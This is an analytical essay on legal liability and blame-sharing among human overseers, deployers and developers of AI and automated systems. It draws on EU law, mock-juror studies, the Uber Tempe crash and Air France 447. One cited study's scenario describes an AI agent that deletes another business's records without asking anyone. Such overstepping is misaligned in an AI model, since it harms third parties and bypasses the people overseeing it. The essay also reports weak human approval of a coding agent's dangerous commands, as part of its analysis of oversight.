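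The user-in-charge rules did not take effect when Parliament passed the 2024 Act, and the official text still marks some of the Act's provisions as prospective. The government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### The overseer under European product liability law

Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe* reports that, according to a European Commission expert group, national liability laws tend to assume that the person operating a system, such as a driver, fully controls it. That makes the person easy to blame even when they had little control. For defective products, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) largely removes the developer's incentive to blame them.

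Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's contribution does not reduce the producer's liability to the victim. But a court may reduce or cancel that liability if the victim was at fault.

In the scan case, the radiologist is a third party. A patient in Europe who proved that the scan reader was defective could recover the whole loss from its developer, even if the radiologist had checked the reading carelessly. The empty-chair defence therefore fails against the patient, and the developer must itself seek any contribution from the absent radiologist or the hospital under national law. The patient's own delay could still reduce the award. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the two *Benavides* bystanders all of their compensatory damages, although European courts usually award much less than American ones.

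An overseer who is also the victim can lose some or all of their compensation through their own fault. This could happen to an inattentive driver who is injured when a supervised car steers into a barrier. Under Article 13, the fault of anyone for whom the victim is responsible also counts. A farmer run over by his own robot may therefore lose some of his compensation if an employee who should have been watching it was asleep.

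The European directive of 1985 made much the same distinctions, but the new directive expressly treats software as a product. It also counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, which may help a patient whose hospital built the scan reader itself.

Article 13 helps the patient only after they have proved a defect. The developer can dispute the defect by arguing that a scan reader that misses some bleeds is still as safe as people are entitled to expect, because its instructions require a radiologist to check every reading. The patient has a good reply, because the directive requires courts to consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use", and hurried checking is foreseeable. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely, although the developer can try to rebut the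 presumption.

Article 15 stops the developer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. The hospital can still agree to indemnify the developer, since that affects only who pays in the end. But the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property or data, and the financial losses that follow from them, so it does not help a firm that loses money because its employee approved an AI agent's bad purchase.

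Governments have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, so the older rules will govern many systems for years. A directive binds governments, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on it directly against a private developer.

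### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. It does not itself give an injured person a right to damages, but its oversight rules could affect how European courts judge a developer or deployer.

Developers, which the Act calls providers, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it safely. Providers must also supply the system in a form that helps overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital that asks one radiologist to sign 400 scans in a day would have trouble showing that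 it gave enough support.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of the problem. The developer must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload and organisation contribute to it. They also think the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. That objection is weaker in the scan case, because the bleed is visible on the scan. A warning about automation bias may also count against the radiologist, because the developer can say the radiologist knew of the danger, even if knowing about the bias did little to prevent it.

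Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review includes medical devices among those products, so the later date will generally apply to a hospital's scan reader.

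Once the duties apply, a breach could help a patient's claims against the developer and the hospital in different ways. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that injured the victim. A scan reader that gave radiologists no practical way to judge its readings might breach Article 14, and the developer would then have to rebut the presumption. A claim against the hospital for breaching Article 26 would depend on national law. In Germany, for example, someone who culpably breaks a law intended to protect others can be liable for the resulting harm, but the courts have yet to decide whether Article 26 is such a law.

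The hospital's records could prove the breach, but the patient may have to act quickly. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, while the product liability directive gives victims three years to sue. A hospital that deletes the logs after seven months may comply with the Act but destroy the best evidence of how fast the radiologist was working.

American courts sometimes treat a breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the legislature passed the statute to protect people like the victim from that kind of accident. The AI Act cannot have this effect for an American hospital, which it does not govern, but it may still provide useful evidence. If a developer requires European radiologists to record their own view before they see the AI's reading, and sells the same system in Ohio without that step, it will struggle to convince an Ohio jury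 that the safer design was not feasible.

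## How mock jurors divide blame between people and AI

Where no statute or contract settles the question, a jury decides how much of the blame an overseer deserves. There have been few such verdicts, and juries seldom give reasons, so researchers have studied the question by describing hypothetical accidents to thousands of people and asking whom they blame.

### When a driver and an automated car both make mistakes

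Awad and Levine (2020) report five experiments with 4,913 Americans. Most participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup, whose job was to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Each driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved and killed a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both had made a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In most of the experiments they also rated how much each had caused the death, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

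When only the backup made a mistake, participants blamed it about equally whether it was a person or a machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the averages. In the first experiment they were 87 for a person and 84 for a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, the machine came off better if its partner was a person:

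| Main driver | Backup | Blame for main driver | Blame for backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |

Replacing one of two machines with a person lowered the other machine's blame by 10 to 15 points. Sharing the car with a machine did not similarly lower a person's blame. In the second experiment, an automated car's blame score was 76 when it drove alone and about 60 when a human backup had also failed to act. Participants thought the person and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference.

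The table also suggests that people do not single out whoever had the final opportunity to prevent an accident, contrary to the intuition behind last clear chance. The backup driver always had that opportunity, but when both drivers were people, participants blamed them equally. Across the five experiments, the effect of acting last ranged from lowering a driver's rating by seven points to raising it by two.

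The gap between person and machine varied a lot across experiments. It was about 17 points in the first two, 11 when participants read what looked like a real news story, and less than three in the last, which had 2,000 participants chosen to represent the US population. Awad and Levine stress that the gap ran the same way in 33 of the 40 demographic groups in that sample. They conclude that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers, so federal rules should set the safety standards. The direction of the result supports them, but a bias of three points in a hundred is a weak reason to take the question away from juries.

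These are also ratings, not shares, so a participant could give both drivers 80. Converting them to shares anyway gives a human backup in an automated car about 56% of the blame in the first experiment and 51% in the representative sample. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* gave George McGee 67%, but he had been reaching for a phone, while the drivers in these stories only failed to swerve.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. This conflicts with the earlier work, in which a person and a machine driving alone both scored about 76. But the two studies compared a car driving itself with a person driving a car, so they don't contradict the finding that a machine gets less blame when it shares control with a person. Perhaps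 the lawyers who expect jurors to be hard on exotic technology are right about cars with no driver, and those who expect jurors to focus on the driver's mistakes are right about the rest.

### Drivers who had little chance to take over

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks its driver to take over at once. The driver fails, and the car crashes. The study recruited 250 people, about 50 for each of five versions of this scenario. The versions differed in whether the driver had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

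Participants understood that distraction made a driver less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they still held a distracted driver about ten points more responsible than an attentive one on a 100-point scale. Their view of how able the driver was to avoid the crash had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned to the driver. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was 56 points lower than the driver's, and the car's was 65 points lower.

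It also made no clear difference whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted off without meaning to. A court would probably want jurors to consider this distinction, since awareness of the risk counts under section 8 of the *Restatement* on apportionment. However, Beckers and colleagues are not sure that it was noticed by participants, whose reasons were much the same in both cases.

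The gap in blame between driver and manufacturer is far larger here than in the earlier car experiments. One likely reason is that the car in the story made no obvious mistake. It met a problem and handed control to the driver, as its maker intended. A lawyer for an injured pedestrian would argue that this handover was the defect, and would call an expert to explain that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act. The participants heard no such argument or testimony, and nobody has shown how much it would change their answers. They were also young, with a median age of 25, and most had seldom or never driven a partly automated car.

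### Doctors who follow the AI and doctors who overrule it

Some legal scholars feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI's unusual advice, since courts favour doctors who do what other doctors do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a sample of 2,000 adults that matched the US population by age, race and sex. In the study's scenarios, an AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard dose or one five times as large. Her doctor either follows the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms her in every case. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

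Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans. The average ratings in the two experiments were:

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
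| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, mock jurors rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Jurors even rated a doctor who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice higher than one who gave the standard dose against it, so the scholars' fear looks misplaced.

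Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication, and the pattern did hold. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Attitudes to AI may have changed in the three years between the surveys, or the wording may have mattered, since the second survey asked people to imagine themselves as jurors in a malpractice trial. Either way, following the AI may not protect a doctor much.

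The researchers also put the case to 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge. The doctors judged the fictional doctor less harshly than American laypeople did. They too gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose.

In both experiments the patient always comes to harm, so advice that the doctor accepted always turns out badly, and advice that the doctor rejected looks right in hindsight. Participants may have been punishing doctors for ignoring a good warning, not simply for disagreeing with a machine. Real trials have the same bias, since no patient sues a doctor who was right to overrule the AI.

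### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. In one version, the radiologist had no AI. In others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it. Two further versions told participants how often the AI was wrong.

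*Beyond the Algorithm*, by the AI company AZmed, reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. 2 Minute Medicine reports that participants judged a radiologist whose AI had also missed the abnormality much like one who had no AI.

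So the AI's reading can hurt the radiologist a good deal when it is right but does little to help when it is wrong. On the whole, jurors did not excuse a radiologist whom the AI had misled, which is bad news for the radiologist in the scan case, whose AI marked the scan as clear. But jurors were asked only whether the radiologist was liable, and the verdict form did not include a developer or hospital. A juror who answered yes might still have given the radiologist 20% of the fault, or 80%, if the form had asked for a percentage.

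Participants judged radiologists less harshly for disagreeing with the AI when they were told its error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a trade report. In the bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% once participants knew the AI's *false discovery rate*, the proportion of its alarms that are false.

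That response is sensible, and the Hand formula supports it. A juror who hears only that the AI found the bleed may assume the AI is nearly always right, so a radiologist's lawyer should want the false discovery rate in evidence. The hospital or the developer will usually have the data. The rate has to come from patients like the hospital's own, because a system that produces few false alarms in a cancer clinic may produce many in a ward where very few patients have cancer.

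### The same missed bleed after one reading or two

The group's next experiment changed only how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, later published in *Nature Health*, had 282 participants and, according to Penn State, used the same hypothetical case as before. In that case, which AJMC (2026) describes, doctors order a brain scan for a patient who may be having a stroke. The AI flags a bleed, the radiologist reports none, and the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug that worsens the bleeding and causes permanent injury.

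Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. In both cases, the radiologist made the same error despite the same correct warning, and the patient suffered the same injury. Assuming the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the 22-point gap is roughly 11 points either way.

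Jury deliberation could widen a gap like this. Suppose each jury has twelve people from the same population and reaches the verdict most of them favoured at the start, as juries often do. After a single reading, at least seven jurors would initially side with the patient in about 95% of juries. After two readings, this would fall to about 47%, with another 22% of juries evenly split. Deliberation could also narrow the gap if a juror pointed out that the second reading had achieved nothing. None of these medical experiments had participants deliberate, so nobody knows which effect is stronger.

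Jurors can rationally treat the two radiologists differently, because negligence depends on conduct and a second look is a precaution even when it fails. One of the experiments that Mayrhofer discusses gives some reason to think that second looks work. But the mock jurors did not know whether second readings catch more bleeds, and their experiment did not measure this. They would presumably have been just as lenient toward a hospital whose second reading lasted only two seconds.

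That lets hospitals look more careful without being more careful. A hospital could have its radiologists open every scan twice and record both readings, but still assign them 400 scans a shift. The patient's lawyer would have to get the timing records to show how little the second reading involved. If a genuine second reading took an extra minute per scan, at $5 a minute, it would cost $2,000 a shift, which a hospital that bought the AI to save time may not want to spend.

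### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court needs percentages of fault that add up to 100, which none of these experiments collected. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American participants to divide fault this way among the victim, the user, the company that built and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four stories in which generative AI played a part in a $100,000 loss. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and the agent, without asking anyone, deletes the records of a neighbour's electronics store that shares the server.

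Just over a third of them (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. Three participants had given identical answers about a leaked book manuscript, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers were quite different:

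| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Company pays under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that made it. The second increased everyone's share proportionally. The third blamed the company less than before, even though it had made the AI.

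Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 71 of them, the victim, the user or both received a noticeably larger share once the AI was removed. Much of that increase is simple scaling, as with the second participant. After allowing for scaling, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift toward the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers. Under laws like California's AB 316, which remove the AI as an excuse, jurors who privately blame the AI may put some of its share on the person who was using it.

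Participants agreed much more on which party was more to blame than on how much blame each deserved. Before assigning percentages, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When the answers were worse for one party than for another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

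The restaurant owner is not quite an overseer, because he had no chance to approve the agent's deletion. A single company both built and deployed the AI, so participants did not have to choose between a deployer and a developer, such as a hospital and its supplier. No experiment appears to have asked mock jurors to divide blame by percentage among an overseer, a deployer and a separate developer, as a court would have to in the scan case.

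People may also answer differently when asked who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Mock jurors who mostly blame a driver may therefore not want the driver to pay most of the damages.

In the last round, some participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as the 50% bar, while an on-screen calculator showed how much money each percentage would be worth. Only ten of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 from people who had not learned the rule. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the figure that made it liable for the user's share too. None of the participants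 who explained a change that crossed the threshold mentioned the rule or the money.

Real juries may do this more often. Best and Donohue, whom the paper also cites, found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim than juries in states with pure comparative negligence, though the cases may also have differed between those states. But the experiment probably understates the effect, because participants had already chosen their percentages and saw a reminder of them. Jurors who hear about the cutoff before choosing a number don't have to change an earlier answer.

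## When operators are blamed for failures they could barely prevent

In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, how much people blamed a driver for a crash did not seem to depend on whether they thought the driver could have avoided it. Blaming an overseer this way is unfair if the overseer had little real control. But some overseers had plenty of control and did not use it, and courts need a way to distinguish them from those who had little.

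### Elish's moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with a highly automated system can end up protecting the machine in the same way. When the system fails, the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a case where people wrongly assign responsibility for a system's actions to an operator who had only limited control over them.

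An operator who had real control and was careless is negligent. A radiologist who has only ten scans to read in a shift, signs off on one without opening it, and misses an obvious bleed deserves most of the blame.

A moral crumple zone also differs from a liability gap, where the patient goes uncompensated but nobody has to blame the radiologist. A gap can become a crumple zone, though. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's account of how responsibility for software gets lost among the many people who build it. When the public wants someone to answer for an accident and the designers are hard to identify, the operator is the most obvious person to blame.

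Elish says misplaced blame can fall on operators "accidentally or intentionally". A developer may add a human reviewer in good faith, and the reviewer may still take the blame because reporters, regulators and courts look first at the person at the controls. Proof of a deliberate plan to shift blame would matter for punitive damages, but the blame can be just as misplaced without such a plan.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. Her cases show that operators can become crumple zones, but they don't establish how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician repeated the dose. The public blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was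 partly because the accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiries, and partly because the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong.

Calling blame "misattributed" requires knowing where it belongs, and Elish offers no standard for deciding that. Her main aviation case shows why one is needed.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. On this type of Airbus, computers normally block any command that would make the plane stall (lose lift from its wings). Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without that protection. One of the junior pilots then pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose and caused a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose.

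The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, but it reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the stick what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

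French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the plane's systems, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish notes that a CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Certification rules had a similar effect. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

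Some of the blame was fair, because the pilots made a basic mistake and had minutes to correct it. But the warnings misled them, and after years of watching an autopilot, the two junior pilots had little practice at flying by hand. Elish wrote before Air France and Airbus stood trial in France for manslaughter, so her account covers how the press and the certification rules treated the pilots, but not the courts' later decisions.

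### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency.

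The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which the National Transportation Safety Board published after a 20-month investigation. The last six seconds went roughly as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
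| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" and predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle and predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

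The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

Uber had weakened emergency braking partly by disabling the Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

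Uber's own software waited one second before any hard braking, to avoid violent stops for false alarms. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a crash after that second, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Vasquez got no alert when the wait began, and when the alarm sounded the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. The wait may have cost Herzberg her life. When it began, the car was about 73 feet away, and at the full braking force that police measured on that road it could have stopped in about 68 feet. (That calculation ignores the moment that brakes take to bite.)

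The evidence against Vasquez is also strong. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down toward where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events, but its data showed no interaction around the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show played, according to Fox News. No trial tested that claim. If it was true, Uber's demands on its drivers were part of the distraction.

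The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid her or reduce the impact. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reports that police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

Uber had made that attention harder to sustain and rarely checked for it. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the system. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed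 the same loop 73 times.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine; and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. This ranking has no legal force, because the board does not assign fault and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in suits for damages.

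When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's braking on after changing the frequency of Uber's own radar. American courts usually exclude later improvements as proof of fault, but they may admit them if the defendant denies that a safer design was feasible.

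### Who paid and who faced charges

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reports, so no jury divided the fault. Vasquez's share would have made little difference to what Uber owed. If a jury had put 40% on Uber, 40% on Vasquez and 20% on Herzberg, Uber, as Vasquez's employer, would have been liable for her share as well as its own, or 80% of the damages. Moving ten points from Uber to Vasquez would not have changed that total.

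Criminal law does not divide fault by percentage, and it has no vicarious liability of that kind. Each defendant is guilty or not guilty, and an employer cannot serve an employee's sentence. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and ordinary carelessness, which is enough for damages, is usually not enough for a conviction. In Arizona, criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do.

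Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that Vasquez, the driver, could face charges. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), Sheila Polk, took over the charging decision because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. She found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no reasons. She asked the police to investigate Vasquez's conduct further.

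In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment means creating a serious risk, so the conviction did not require proof that she caused the death. If she completed her probation, a court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour.

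*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post by the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably have responded in an instant. This is a good question about the alarm, which left her a fifth of a second to respond. It is a weaker defence of Vasquez, because she was supposed to watch the road rather than wait for an alarm, and a driver who was watching would have had much longer.

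Vasquez was partly at fault, but it was unfair that she was charged and Uber was not. Uber's managers had removed her partner, disabled a working safety system and left the recordings unwatched. A crime by the company may have been hard to prove because its failures were spread over many people and months. That difficulty is the accountability gap that Elish describes, and Vasquez was the only person prosecutors could easily blame for the death.

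### A driver who blamed Autopilot

Sympathy for overseers can also go too far. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and went through the front wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* that the driver told the sheriff's office an automated driving system was engaged. Avila's family sued him and Tesla within a week. The sheriff's office found no evidence of a mechanical fault.

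The NTSB then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If that is right, blaming the driver for the car's speed would not be blaming him for Autopilot's failure, because he set the speed himself.

That finding does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and it may not clear Tesla. George McGee was also pressing the accelerator before the *Benavides* crash, and the jury still assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. But McGee's car was steering itself, and the case against Tesla rested on months of recorded inattention and on the use of Autopilot on a road that its manual ruled out. Avila's family would need comparable evidence, such as proof that the design led the driver to confuse the pedals or that the car should have refused full acceleration toward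 a house.

Without the car's data from the crash, a jury would have to decide whether to believe the driver, and an overseer whose system really had failed would have just as much trouble proving it.

### Four conditions for blaming an overseer

These cases suggest four things that an overseer needs before it is fair to blame them for failing to prevent harm:

- *Information.* The overseer could tell that something was wrong. The Therac-25 technicians could not. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give another example, the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about important differences in a new subsystem before a series of fatal accidents.
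- *Time.* There was long enough between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment when acting would have helped.
- *Authority.* The overseer had the power and the practical means to stop or correct the system, and would not have been punished for using them.
- *A sustainable workload.* A careful person could have kept up the necessary attention for the whole shift.

Blaming an operator is wrong to the extent that a careful person in the same role would also have lacked one of these conditions, and responsibility then belongs with whoever failed to provide it. But the missing condition must have contributed to the failure. An overloaded radiologist who read a scan properly, saw the bleed and ignored it cannot blame the workload. Nor can overseers use a shortage they created as an excuse. Vasquez had only one second to react because she had been looking down for the previous five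 seconds.

| Case | Information | Time | Authority | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Contradictory warnings | About four minutes | Yes, but the pilots' controls could conflict | A sudden emergency after long monitoring |
| Tempe | A clear view of the road | Two to four seconds if attentive | Could brake or steer at any moment | Doubtful for one person |
| Katy | Not yet known | Not yet known | Pressed the accelerator himself | Ordinary driving |
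| Scan with a visible bleed, 400-scan shift | On the scan | About 72 seconds in an eight-hour day | Could refuse to sign | Not sustainable |

Most of these conditions already matter in negligence law, because an overseer who lacked information, time or authority has usually not breached any duty. However, no court applies them as a formal test, and they do not produce a percentage of blame. Workload is the condition a jury is most likely to overlook if it hears only about the missed error.

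One objection is that the workload condition would excuse almost everyone. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods, so any overseer of a good system could claim that the job was impossible. Kroll and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they think accident investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could. That assumption is sensible for investigators, who would miss design flaws if they stopped at "the driver wasn't looking". But a court cannot make it, because the court has to decide whether the operator took care.

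The better answer is to separate lapses that a careful person would eventually make from choices that a careful person would not make. The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency may help explain why a driver who had completed the loop 73 times thought it safe to look away, but she still chose to stream a show, which broke a rule she had been taught. She had also been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and the investigators found no evidence of fatigue. If she had left her phone at home and let her mind wander for five seconds near the end of a long shift, the car, running the same software, would still have killed the pedestrian, but most of the blame would have belonged to Uber.

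## Do liability rules reward oversight designed to absorb blame?

An overseer who had too little time or information to prevent a failure can still take most of the blame for it. If that also saves the developer money, the law may be encouraging companies to create such roles. The suspicion rests on four claims:

1. When a supervised AI system causes harm, the overseer takes some share of the fault.
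2. The overseer's share lowers what the developer expects to pay.
3. A weak overseer costs less than an effective one.
4. Developers respond to what they expect to pay.

If all four claims are true, a developer gains by adding a weak overseer and gains too little by improving that overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the point to AI agents, where a supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability while the designer of the faulty memory system behind the error is not. But the four claims do not show that any developer creates an overseer's role to shift blame, because a company can profit from an arrangement it chose for other reasons.

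### What a token overseer is worth to the developer

Suppose an AI system makes decisions alone, and one in 1,000 is a mistake that causes a $1 million injury. The expected harm is $1,000 per decision. If every victim sues and wins, and nobody else is at fault, the developer expects to pay all of it.

Adding a token overseer who catches 30% of the errors reduces the expected harm to $700. If the jury puts 33% of the fault on the developer, as it did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, and each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the developer pays $231 and saves $769 per decision. Only $300 of that saving comes from harm the overseer prevents. The other $469 is harm that still happens but that someone else bears, whether the overseer, an employer, an insurer, or, if none of them can pay, the victim.

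Real overseers can be weaker than this. In Anthropic's test, people approving a coding agent's commands blocked 13.6% of the dangerous ones. An overseer with that record would prevent $136 of harm and shift about $579 to other people. Even an overseer who caught nothing would save the developer $670 if juries divided the fault the same way.

An effective overseer who catches 80% of the errors reduces the harm to $200 and the developer's payment to $66. Compared with the token overseer, that prevents another $500 of harm but saves the developer only $165. If the improvement cost $300 per decision, it would be well worth making, but the developer would lose $135 by paying for it. At any cost between $165 and $500, the improvement would be worth making but would lose the developer money.

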